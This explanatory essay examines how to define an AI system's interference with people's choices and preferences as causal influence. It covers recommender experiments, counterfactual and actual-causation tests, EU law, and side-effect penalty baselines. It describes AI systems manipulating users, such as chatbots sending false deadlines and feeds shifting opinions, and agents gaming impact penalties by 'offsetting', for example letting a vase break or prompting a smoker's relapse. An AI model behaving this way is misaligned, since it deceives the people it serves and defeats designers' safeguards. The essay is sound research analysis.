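# Defining interference with human choices and preferences as causal influence

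## What does it mean to define interference as causal influence?

A causal definition of interference determines when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has meddled with a person's choices or preferences. Applying it means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had acted differently or been absent. If the person's choices or preferences differ between the two cases, the system has influenced them. This influence counts as interference only if it is of a kind the definition rules out. AI safety researchers have developed such definitions largely for recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or articles each user sees.

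*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on whether a recommender changes its users' political opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American X users to keep to one of two randomly assigned feeds for about seven weeks. The chronological feed showed only posts from accounts the user followed, while the algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and reordered the rest. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not detectably change.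 People who switched the other way showed no comparable shift in opinion.

So the feed influenced some opinions. Whether it interfered depends on four other questions that cannot be answered from the data, and anyone who writes a causal definition of interference has to answer all four.

One blank in the definition is the *protected variable*, the feature of a person that the definition is meant to protect. The seven weeks on X's feed count as interference if that variable is policy opinions, but not if it is party loyalty.

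The definition also needs a *baseline*, the alternative course of events used for comparison. Gauthier and colleagues treated algorithmic ranking as the influence and used the chronological feed as the baseline. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, compared its redesigned feeds with the platform's default ranking, so its baseline on X was the algorithmic feed.

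The definition also depends on which *causal routes* count. X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some of those people went on to follow conservative accounts. As a result, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. Someone who thinks a reader's own decision to follow an account makes the later influence legitimate will exclude the influence that came through those follows, while someone who thinks the feed steered the decision will include it.

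Finally, the definition needs a *measure* of influence and a threshold at which influence becomes interference. Someone has to decide, for example, whether five people in a hundred is a lot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which treats beliefs as the thing to protect and uses a set of flip cards as its baseline, reports odds ratios, where 1.0 means no effect. Gauthier and colleagues report percentage points and standard deviations. None of these scales has a built-in threshold for interference.

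A causal definition leaves much to be specified, but its main appeal is that it doesn't require a list of good preferences. A rule that recommenders should foster good preferences does, and somebody with the standing to write that list would have to do so, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call an "unenviable task". A causal definition promises to protect self-determination without the list, because it allows a person to end up wanting anything, provided the system did not cause it, or did not cause it by a forbidden route. It also seems to avoid some hard questions about honesty and awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which works by honest argument, but one can compare two courses of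 events without making that distinction.

Defining interference as causal influence only partly avoids value judgments, because they are still needed to fill in what the definition leaves open. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a toy model in which an AI system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. They point out that the same mathematics could describe a different situation in which the influence is welcome. If that is right, causal structure alone cannot identify the influence that people object to.

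### A graph with three variables

The definitions in this literature share a few mathematical tools, which can be illustrated with three variables. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the post that a recommender shows (*D*, for decision), the reader's opinion (*O*) and whether the reader clicks (*U*, for utility, since the recommender's goal is clicks). A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Here, one arrow goes from post to opinion, one from opinion to click, and one from post to click, because some posts attract clicks whatever the reader thinks.

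The arrows show which variables depend on which, but not how strongly. For that, the model needs a *structural function* for each variable, which computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a background term for everything left out of the graph. Once a reader's background terms are fixed, the functions determine every other variable, so the model also determines what she would have thought if the feed had shown her something different.

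Suppose a hundred readers may each see one of two posts, a football report (*D* = 0) or a partisan column (*D* = 1). Ten readers hold strongly partisan opinions whichever post they see. Thirty become strongly partisan only if they see the column. Sixty stay moderate either way. Every reader clicks on the football report with probability 0.2. Moderates click on the column with probability 0.2, and partisans click on it with probability 0.6.

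The *intervention* do(*D* = 1) replaces the rule that normally chooses the post with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from using the recommender's logs to find people who saw the column. If the recommender already sends partisan columns to partisans, the column's readers in the logs will be far more partisan than everyone else, even if the column has never changed anyone's mind. The intervention removes that pattern by cutting the arrow into *D*. Random assignment, as in the X experiment, does the same in real feeds.

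*O*₁ is a reader's opinion under do(*D* = 1), and *O*₀ is her opinion under do(*D* = 0). These are her *potential outcomes*. The *total effect* of the column compared with the football is the average difference between them, through every causal path. Forty readers are partisan under the column and ten under the football, so the total effect on opinion is 30 points. The column gets 36 clicks on average, 24 from the forty partisans and 12 from the sixty moderates, while the football gets 20, so the total effect on clicks is 16.

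Each reader sees only one of the two posts, so nobody observes both of her potential outcomes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this the fundamental challenge of causal inference and list the assumptions needed to estimate average effects despite it. These include that nothing unmeasured affects both which item a person receives and how she responds, and that every item had some chance of reaching her. This matters for interference because any wrong is done to individuals, while the evidence is about averages. Suppose the column had turned 35 moderates into partisans and 5 partisans into moderates. The total effect would still be 30 points, but 40 people would have changed. Similarly, a null result such as the one for party loyalty on X could come from opposite changes that cancel out.

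The total effect combines the direct and indirect routes. To separate them, let *U*(1, *O*₀) be the number of clicks the column would get if readers held the opinions they would have had after the football. Ten partisans clicking at a rate of 0.6 and ninety moderates at 0.2 would give 24 clicks. Of the column's 16 extra clicks, 4 therefore come directly from the post (24 minus 20) and 12 come through changed opinions (36 minus 24). The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls these the natural direct and natural indirect effects, and shows that they add up to the total effect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. To isolate the effect that runs through attendance, it considers the test results students would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would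 have been online.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, Pearl (2013) extended the idea to any chosen set of routes through a graph, without holding the variables on the other routes fixed. Definitions that forbid some routes and allow others depend on this extension. But the method has two awkward features, both of which appear in the toy numbers.

*U*(1, *O*₀) describes a reader who has seen the column but holds the opinion she would have formed without seeing it. Randomizing the feed never produces such a reader, so her behaviour has to be inferred from the model. The size of a route's effect can also depend on what happens along the other routes. The 12 clicks above were measured with the column on the screen. The textbook also allows the indirect effect to be defined with the original post kept in place, so that everyone sees the football but holds the opinions that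 the column would have produced. Partisans and moderates click on football equally often, so this effect is zero. A definition has to specify which indirect effect it means, because changed opinions add 12 clicks if the recommender shows the column and none if it shows the football.

A usable definition of interference must permit some influence, and the difficulty is to say which. *D* has to take some value, and neither value leaves readers alone. Ten readers are partisan after the football, forty after the column, and a blank screen would have effects of its own. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) state in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that any recommender policy has some influence on preferences. Systems built with good intentions influence people too. Four of the five rankings in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* were meant to reduce polarization,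 and polarization was among the three outcomes that moved. One could define zero influence relative to a baseline, such as the system switched off, but a system that met this standard would leave every choice exactly as it would have been without it, and it is hard to see why anyone would use it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they compared eight candidate objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences can change. Each objective either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best the system could do was nothing.

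### Three families of definition

The proposals fall into three groups, by whether the wrong of interference depends on what happened to the person, what the system stood to gain, or what the person can still do.

Definitions by effect depend on whether the person ended up different. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measure how far users' preferences under a given recommender depart from "safe shifts", which are preference changes that the designers trust, such as those that would occur if the recommendations were random. The measure doesn't depend on how the recommender changed people's preferences. In the toy example, thirty readers in a hundred turned partisan, which counts as interference if the football is the baseline and the threshold is below thirty. The weakness is that an accurate report that corrected thirty readers' mistakes about the economy would get the same score.

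Definitions by incentive depend on whether the system does better at its own objective by changing the person. In the example, changing readers' opinions gains the recommender 12 clicks, and Everitt and colleagues call this kind of dependence an instrumental control incentive. Any nonzero difference counts, but only through the path from the post to the opinion to the click. One remedy they suggest would remove the incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from readers' original opinions. The column then earns 24 and the football 20, and the column's effect on opinions no longer adds to its score. The recommender still shows the column because 24 is more than 20, and thirty readers still turn partisan. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude such side effects from their definition, and Farquhar and colleagues likewise distinguish removing the incentive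 to influence something from trying not to influence it.

The two families also disagree when a system has an incentive to influence people but doesn't act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this can happen when the system lacks data, training or capacity. A system with random settings could also in principle, though with tiny probability, behave as manipulatively as any other. They conclude that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, but still expect a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from incentives in their training. That expectation seems the best case for defining interference by incentives. Incentives are a poor test of whether a particular reader has suffered interference, but a much better guide to which systems are likely to interfere.

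Some definitions are based on preserved ability, meaning how well the person could achieve each of a range of goals she might have with the system running, compared with it off. If the column has converted a reader but she can still find the football, the opposing column or the off switch whenever she wants, she has lost nothing by this standard. Many people will find that too lenient, but the standard is stricter in other cases. If a feed buries all coverage of a local election, a reader who would have had trouble following the election, had she wanted to, is worse off. This is true even if she never looked for the coverage and her opinions and clicks are exactly what they would have been without the feed.

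## Does interference always change what a person does?

Under the simplest causal rule, someone interferes with a person's choice only if the person would have chosen differently but for the influence. Lawyers call this a *but-for test*. By this test, nobody interfered with the reader whose feed buried the local election, because she would have made the same choice anyway.

The rule fits most clear cases, and European legislators have written it into two laws. But it fails when one person manipulates or controls another who would have made the same choice anyway.

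### The rule in European law

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), better known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, defines when a trader "materially distorts" a consumer's behaviour. The trader does so by impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, thereby causing "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". The definition is unchanged in the consolidated text dated 27 September (European Union, 2026).

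To be unfair, a practice must do more than change a decision. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to decide, and under the general test that Local Government Lawyer quotes, the trader must also have fallen short of professional diligence. In a recital, the European Union explicitly accepts product placement and incentives, which may influence what people buy without impairing their ability to decide. However, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2013 ruling, summarised in IPPT's *CJEU defines 'misleading' and 'transactional decision' in Directive 2005/29*. It included any decision directly related to whether to purchase a product, which in the terms used here widened the protected variable.

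The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, borrows the test. Its Article 5(1)(a) concerns techniques that distort people's behaviour, "causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". That wording survived the amendments of July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the prohibition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

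1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behaviour: they appreciably impair people's ability to decide in an informed way, and so lead to a decision those people would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

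In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The guidelines are not binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

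Read literally, the third condition is a but-for test on a particular person's decision. Under the European Commission's looser reading, the effects on behaviour need not have fully materialised, as long as there is enough to indicate that the technique is likely to have them or capable of having them. Authorities normally consider the "average" individual in the targeted group, but they look at specific individuals when that test is hard to apply, for instance because the manipulation is personalised. No one has to intend the distortion. In one example from the Commission's guidelines, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and steers them into excessive exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, the prohibition applies even though the provider meant to keep them healthy.

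The Commission then uses a different counterfactual to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. It writes that manipulation leads people to decisions they might not have made had they been fully aware of the influences at work. This comparison keeps the technique in place and adds knowledge of it, whereas the third condition compares the decision with what would have happened without the technique. The two comparisons can give different results. Someone who knows that an app's flattery is calculated, and subscribes because of it anyway, would make the same decision with full awareness but perhaps not without the flattery. The legislators seem to have wanted to cover such people, since the European Commission's *Recital 29* mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist.

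Both baselines concern decisions and behaviour, so they can miss a system that changes what a person wants now but changes what she does only much later. In the meantime, an authority that looks for a distorted decision will find none. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) pointed out this gap in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* while the law was still a draft, and proposed also prohibiting the purposeful distortion of preferences. The final text still refers to behaviour, although the Commission's guidelines extend the concept of impairment to the forming of opinions and beliefs.

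How this works in practice is unknown. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. But about a year after the guidelines appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

### Three ways to interfere without changing the choice

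The best-known case comes from a debate about moral responsibility. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and if Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will step in and make sure that he decides in favour. Jones decides in favour by himself, so Black does nothing.

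Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for what he did, although he could not have done otherwise. The case is also awkward for the but-for rule. Jones would have made the same choice if Black had never existed, so under the rule there is no interference. Yet Black would have forced that choice if Jones had been about to decide otherwise. A user is in Jones's position if a recommender leaves her feed alone for as long as she reads what its operator wants her to read, but would reorder the feed if she stopped.

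The rule can be defended in Black's case on the grounds that he didn't interfere with anybody, but that defense doesn't work in cases of *preemption*, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. Suppose a customer is considering an expensive loan. A lender's chatbot sends her a false message that the offer ends at midnight, and she signs. A broker's chatbot was also monitoring her, and if she hadn't signed within an hour, it would have sent her the same lie and she would have signed then. Because she would have signed without the lender's lie, the rule implies that the lender didn't interfere with her. The broker didn't either, since its chatbot sent nothing. By the rule, then, nobody interfered with her, even though a lie got her to sign.

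The two obvious ways to fix the rule both have problems. The first describes the choice more finely, so that signing at ten is a different choice from signing at eleven, and the lender caused the customer to sign at ten. But then a polite reminder that makes someone sign a minute earlier also changes her choice, as does nearly everything else. The second compares what happened with a world in which neither chatbot lies. The customer doesn't sign in that world, so the two chatbots together made a difference. This comparison gets her situation right, but it doesn't distinguish the lender, who deceived her, from the broker, who would have deceived her but didn't.

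The law's looser test works better here than the strict one. An authority that asks whether a false deadline is capable of distorting an average customer's decision can ignore the second liar who was ready to deceive the customer if the first had not. But the authority then judges the technique without establishing whether it worked on this customer.

Threats raise a separate problem for the but-for rule, as two examples from Frankfurt's paper show. In both, Jones has already decided to do something when another person threatens him with a severe penalty unless he does it. In the first, the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts out of fear alone. In the second, he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on his earlier decision. Jones would have acted the same way without the threat in both cases, so by the but-for rule he suffered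 no interference in either. That is believable in the second case but hard to accept in the first.

### Nozick's baseline and Pettit's control

Robert Nozick's account in *Coercion*, also published in 1969, is based on the options a person faces, not on what she would have done without the threat. A threat makes the consequences of some action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes them better. Roughly, one person coerces another when he makes a threat to get her to do something, she does it, and avoiding the threatened consequence is part of her reason. The threat therefore coerced the frightened Jones, who acted only from fear, but not the resolved Jones, who acted for his own reason.

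Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what "normal and expected" means. Nozick considers a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick also describes a drug dealer who refuses to sell to a regular customer unless the customer beats somebody up. The dealer has no moral duty to supply drugs, so this looks like an offer by the moral baseline, but it is a threat compared with what usually happens, because the customer could normally buy the drugs for money. Nozick suggests that when the two baselines give different results, we should use the course of events that the person receiving the proposal would prefer, which makes both proposals threats.

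This seems to give the right answers, but it needs moral premises to do so. Even a causal graph with perfect numbers on every arrow would not include the fact that the owner has no right to beat the slave. Nozick's account also covers only coercion. It doesn't cover the lie about midnight, which changed what the customer believed about her options but not the options themselves, or Black, who never threatened anybody.

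Philip Pettit's work on political freedom deals with Black more directly. In *Republican Freedom: Three Axioms, Four Theorems* (2008), he calls it *alien control* when one person controls another's choice in a way that takes away her own control over it. Standing guard over her choice is alien control even if the guard never has to act, but giving her honest reasons is not, since she remains free to ignore them. If she knows about the guard, she may also censor herself to keep him happy, so that he gets his way without acting. Pettit also allows for interference without alien control, when the person herself controls the interference, as when she has asked for it on her own terms.

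Suppose Jones would perform the action nine times in ten if left alone, and ten times in ten with Black in the room. Black's presence changes what Jones does only in the one case in ten where Jones is not inclined to act. When we apply the but-for rule to what Jones actually did, we consider only the inclination he happened to have. On Pettit's account, we also consider what would have happened if he had been inclined otherwise.

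Some will think it is too broad to count the bare ability to interfere as alien control. The operator of a large platform could rearrange almost anyone's feed, so all its users would be under alien control all the time. A narrower definition would require that the operator be disposed to use the ability when users stray from what it wants. But a disposition that nothing has triggered doesn't affect what users read or do, so an auditor would have to find it in the system's code or trigger it in a test. And once there are checks on the operator, someone has to decide how strong they must be to make the power acceptable, which is a political question rather than a causal one.

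### Actual causation

The problem in the loan case is narrower. One lie worked, but another was in reserve and would have produced the same outcome, so the but-for rule does not count the first lie as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their definition of *actual causation*, the relation between a particular outcome and the particular events that caused it, partly for such cases. *Causes and Explanations* (2005) gives the main version, and Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) simplifies it. Under the later version, an event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, both actually happened. Second, there is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change the event, the outcome no longer occurs. Third, no smaller part of the event meets the second condition by itself.

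Let *L* be 1 if the lender's chatbot lies and 0 if it doesn't. Define *B* the same way for the broker's chatbot, and let *C* be 1 if the customer signs and 0 otherwise. The broker's chatbot lies if and only if the lender's hasn't, so *B* = 1 − *L*. One lie is enough to make the customer sign, so *C* is the larger of *L* and *B*. In the actual case, *L* = 1, *B* = 0 and *C* = 1.

The but-for test sets *L* to 0 and lets everything else respond. *B* becomes 1, and *C* stays at 1. Halpern and Pearl also allow us to hold *B* at 0, its actual value, while setting *L* to 0. Now nobody lies to the customer, and *C* falls to 0, so the lender's lie is a cause of her signing. The broker's lie is not a cause, because it never happened. Holding *B* at 0 blocks the broker's backup lie, which would occur only because the test removed the lender's lie. A similar method isolated the clicks that came through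 changed opinions.

If both chatbots lie at the same moment and either lie would have been enough, the case is one of *overdetermination*. *B* is 1 whatever *L* is, so setting *L* to 0 doesn't change the outcome, even with *B* frozen at its actual value of 1. By Halpern's 2015 definition, the two lies together are a cause, and each lie alone is only part of one. The 2005 definition counts each lie as a cause by itself, because it also allows *B* to be set, within limits, to a value it did not take. A definition of interference built on the 2015 definition should presumably count parts of causes too. Otherwise, two manipulators could excuse themselves by acting at the same time.

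Frankfurt's case has the same equations as the loan, with Jones's own inclination in place of *L* and Black's intervention in place of *B*. Black intervenes only if Jones isn't so inclined, and either the inclination or the intervention is enough for the action. Under the definition, Jones's inclination is the cause and Black's readiness is not, whichever variables are frozen. Halpern and Pearl agree with the but-for rule about Black, and Pettit disagrees with both. Halpern and Pearl's result seems right for a definition meant to identify who did what to whom, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether Jones was free.

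The matching equations also show that the mathematics alone settles little. The same variable is the cause in both graphs, yet the customer suffered interference and Jones made up his own mind. The cases differ because the variable stands for a lie in the customer's graph and for Jones's own inclination in his. Carroll, Foote and colleagues' remark about the conspiracy theorist also applies here.

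### From causes to harms

The AI Act's fourth condition is about harm. Two papers from 2022 use causal models to define harm, and their definitions give different results for the loan.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson compare the utility a person actually got with what the same person would have got under a default action. The harm is how much better the person would have done under the default, or zero if they would have done no better. Their example is two treatments for a disease that half of untreated patients survive. The first cures 60 patients in 100 and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 and kills 20 through an allergic reaction. Both treatments leave 80 patients recovered, but half of the 20 killed by the second would have survived untreated, so it harms about 10 patients, while the first harms none.

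Suppose the loan costs the customer €1,000 and the default action is for the lender's chatbot to stay silent. Under that default, the broker's chatbot lies instead, she signs, and she still loses €1,000. The shortfall is zero, so on this measure the lender did not harm her. The measure compares whole courses of events, so like the but-for rule, it misses a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Counting only the effect that runs through the lender's lie, while holding the broker's chatbot to what it actually did, would correct this.

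*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, includes that repair in its definition. An action harms someone if it causes, in roughly Halpern and Pearl's sense, an outcome that is worse for her than an alternative and that leaves her utility below a *default* level. The lender's lie caused the customer to sign rather than not sign, and being €1,000 poorer puts her below any sensible default for someone who was only looking, so the lender harmed her. The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit her, and it has to be specified separately from the causal graph. Whether a company that withholds a discount has harmed a customer depends on whether the default includes the discount.

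Neither definition of harm can simply serve as a definition of interference. If the threat frightened Jones into doing something that was good for him, he is no worse off for having done it. The action is then not a harm under either definition, whether or not the terror itself was, even though the threat plainly took the decision out of his hands. European law has the same gap by design. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, which it places outside the prohibition because significant harm is unlikely. Using harm as the test also brings back the list of what is good for people that a causal definition was supposed to avoid.

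### What the repairs cost

Nozick's expected course of events and the default utility of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern both involve moral judgments. This weakens the case for a definition whose appeal was its neutrality, though people can at least state such judgments openly and argue about them.

Actual causation requires fewer moral premises but far more facts, as the two Joneses show. Let *D* = 1 if Jones had already decided to act and *T* = 1 if he receives the threat. The frightened Jones acts from terror whenever there is a threat, and on his own decision otherwise. The resolved Jones acts on his own decision whenever he has made one, and gives in to the threat otherwise. Both men act if *D* or *T* is 1 and not otherwise, so an experimenter who could set both variables at will would record identical behaviour from them in all four combinations. Yet when both variables are 1, the threat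 causes the frightened Jones to act but not the resolved Jones. To tell them apart, the model needs another variable for what moved Jones at the time, and somebody has to observe it. A platform that randomises its feeds is in a worse position than this experimenter, because it controls only the post, which corresponds to the threat, and not what the reader had already decided to do.

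## Which baseline should influence be measured against?

One way to measure a system's influence on a person is to take the distance between her preferences under the system's *policy*, the rule by which it picks its actions, and the preferences she would have had under a *baseline policy*. This avoids disputes about what caused her choices, but the distance can be large, small or zero depending on the baseline.

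Suppose a reader regularly chooses between two kinds of article, A and B. Her chance of choosing A starts at 0.50. Without the system, her friends and the news would raise it by 0.01 a step, to 0.60 after ten steps. With the system, it rises by 0.025 a step and reaches 0.75.

She has moved by 0.25 from her starting state, and is 0.15 away from where she would be if the system had never acted. A one-step baseline lets the system act as it did until the latest step, then pauses it for that step alone. She would have moved by 0.01 in that step and in fact moved by 0.025, so the measured influence is 0.015, as it is at every step. If the designers cap influence at 0.02 per step, the cap never triggers, even though after another ten steps at this rate she chooses A every time.

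The baseline could also be a human doing the same job, such as an editor who picks articles for her. If the editor would have brought her to 0.70, the system's influence is 0.05.

The table adds another system, which hides whatever was moving the reader and so keeps her at 0.50.

| Baseline | Influence if the system takes her to 0.75 | Influence if the system keeps her at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting state | 0.25 | 0 |
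| The system never acts | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The system pauses for one step | 0.015 at each step | 0.01 at each step |
| A human editor, who would take her to 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

### Sushi, vases and smokers

The starting-state, never-acting and one-step baselines come from research on side effects, which asks how to stop a robot from breaking things on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward, so that at each step it receives

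*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁).

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *a* is the robot's action, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures the distance between the two states, and β sets how much that distance matters. If the state includes a person's preferences, the formula also penalises influence on those preferences.

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and distance measure on a simple learning agent in small grid worlds, scoring the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human, and the agent can reach its goal just as fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. The agent scored 0.8 with no penalty, but 0 with the starting-state baseline and either of two distance measures, because it took the sushi away. The penalty gave it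 a reason to prevent the meal, since a world in which the human has eaten the sushi differs from the starting state.

Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference, a narrower use of the word than the one here. The starting-state baseline would also reward it in the reader's case. A system that does nothing loses 0.10 by step ten because she drifts on her own. It can avoid the loss by pushing her back by 0.01 at every step, and its measured influence is then zero. Such a baseline does not work for anyone who is supposed to change, such as a student.

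The never-acting baseline passed the sushi test, because the human also eats the sushi if the agent never acts. It failed a test in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its destruction and the agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. With several of the distance measures, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent lost points for as long as the vase stayed intact, and it could stop losing them by letting the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

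Suppose a company rewards its app once, when a smoker quits. Without the app she would still be smoking, so each day she doesn't smoke adds to the app's measured influence. Once it has received the reward, an app penalized for influence does best if she relapses.

Under the one-step baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, the agent is penalized for a change only once, at the step when it makes the change. Undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no motive to undo it. In the experiments, this baseline passed both the sushi and vase tests.

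Its weakness is that it misses delayed effects. Suppose that instead of nudging the reader ten times, the system gets her to follow an account at the first step, and the account then pushes her by 0.015 a step. A plain one-step comparison shows 0.015 at the first step and nothing afterwards, because the account keeps posting whether or not the system pauses. Krakovna and colleagues address this with an *inaction rollout*. At each step, they predict two futures in which the system stays idle from then on. The first starts from the actual state, and the second from the state that would have resulted if the system had just paused. At the step when she follows the account, the two predictions for step ten are 0.75 and 0.60, so the comparison shows the full 0.15 at the step where the system causes it.

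Rollouts don't catch the original ten nudges, because each adds only 0.015 to every later step. To catch those, the designers would have to add up the steps and decide how to count a step back. If steps back reduce the total, the smoker's app has an incentive to make her relapse again. If they increase it, the system has an incentive never to correct its own mistakes.

Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) showed in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the one-step baseline has the second problem even with rollouts. Her example is a car that must accelerate to reach its destination, with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The rollout penalises the car for accelerating, because it would hit the pedestrian if it then did nothing. The car receives this penalty whatever it does next. Once it is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome,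 so the collision adds no further penalty, but braking probably does. The system that got the reader to follow the account is in the same position at step five. Suggesting that she unfollow it would count as new influence, but leaving her alone would not.

Vika would rather return to the never-acting baseline and handle offsetting through the task reward. The company could pay the app for each day the user doesn't smoke, so that the app would lose more from a relapse than it would gain. This works if the designers can say which changes belong to the task, which is easy enough for smoking or a vase. But if someone asks a chatbot for help with a tax form and comes away with a different view of taxation, the reward doesn't cover that view. Under the never-acting baseline, the chatbot then has a reason to change the person's view back, however good their reasons were for changing it.

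The gridworld results show what each baseline rewards, but they are weak evidence of how well anyone could apply it to people. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Nobody has the equivalent for a recommender, which would be a perfect model of how each user's preferences would develop without it.

Experiments can replace part of that model. To estimate the one-step effect, a platform can pause the system for randomly chosen users and look at their next choice. This barely inconveniences users, but by the usual sample-size formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.015 requires about 17,000 people in each group. Detecting the never-acting gap of 0.15 takes about 150 per group, but one group must go without the system for all ten steps. If the steps are months, few people will agree to that, and those who do may not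 be typical.

### When doing nothing is not neutral

Both inaction baselines rely on the assumption that doing nothing is a harmless default. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a winding road, which crashes if its driver does nothing. Measured against inaction, a self-driving system receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

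The effect of a pause depends on what has already been said in the conversation. Suppose a chatbot has told a patient that some studies link her medicine to heart disease and is about to add that better studies found no link. If it pauses there, she hears only about the link. Measured against that pause, adding the reassuring evidence counts as influence, while a reply that leaves her frightened counts as having no effect.

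The meaning of "never acting" also matters. Krakovna and colleagues keep the system in place but have it do nothing. They also mention work by Armstrong and Levinstein that compares the actual world with one in which nobody ever turns the system on. The difference hardly matters for a robot in a grid world, but it can matter for a commercial recommender. The company might notice an idle system and replace it. If the company had never launched one, users might have spent the time on a competitor's app. Another company's algorithm could then be the cause of the reader's drift to 0.60.

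In the comments on Krakovna's post, Alexander Turner suggested instead training a "dumber" policy and using it as the baseline for each step, to help capture what should normally happen. The car would then stay on the road. Krakovna told another commenter that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen, because describing what should happen usually takes human input for each environment. Turner's suggestion probably can't avoid that input, because somebody has to choose the dumber policy. For example, a simple policy for recommending articles could pick the newest articles, the most popular ones or random ones.

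In *Constructive Alignment*, a theoretical paper on AI systems that change what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) say that minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some settings, but that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. A good tutor changes what pupils care about, and few people would want a tutoring system that scored well by leaving pupils' preferences unchanged.

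The human baseline allows useful influence, but it also allows whatever else the humans do. A system that sells cars may use every trick of an ordinary car salesman and still be measured as having no influence. Because the measure is a distance, with no direction, it also counts influencing someone less than the human would have. If the editor would have brought the reader to 0.85 and the system takes her to 0.75, the system scores 0.10, and the easiest way to lower that score is to push her harder. Designers could count only influence beyond the human's, but they would then need to know in which direction the human would have pushed. Many systems have no human baseline because they do work that no human has done, such as choosing several hundred posts a day for each of a hundred million people.

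What would happen without the system can also be the problem. Suppose A in the reader's example is placing a bet. A system that helps her stay at 0.50 when she would have drifted to 0.60 still has an influence of 0.10 against the never-acting baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing preferences encode harms such as addiction or discrimination. They think intervention may then be needed to preserve a person's agency.

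### A budget for influence

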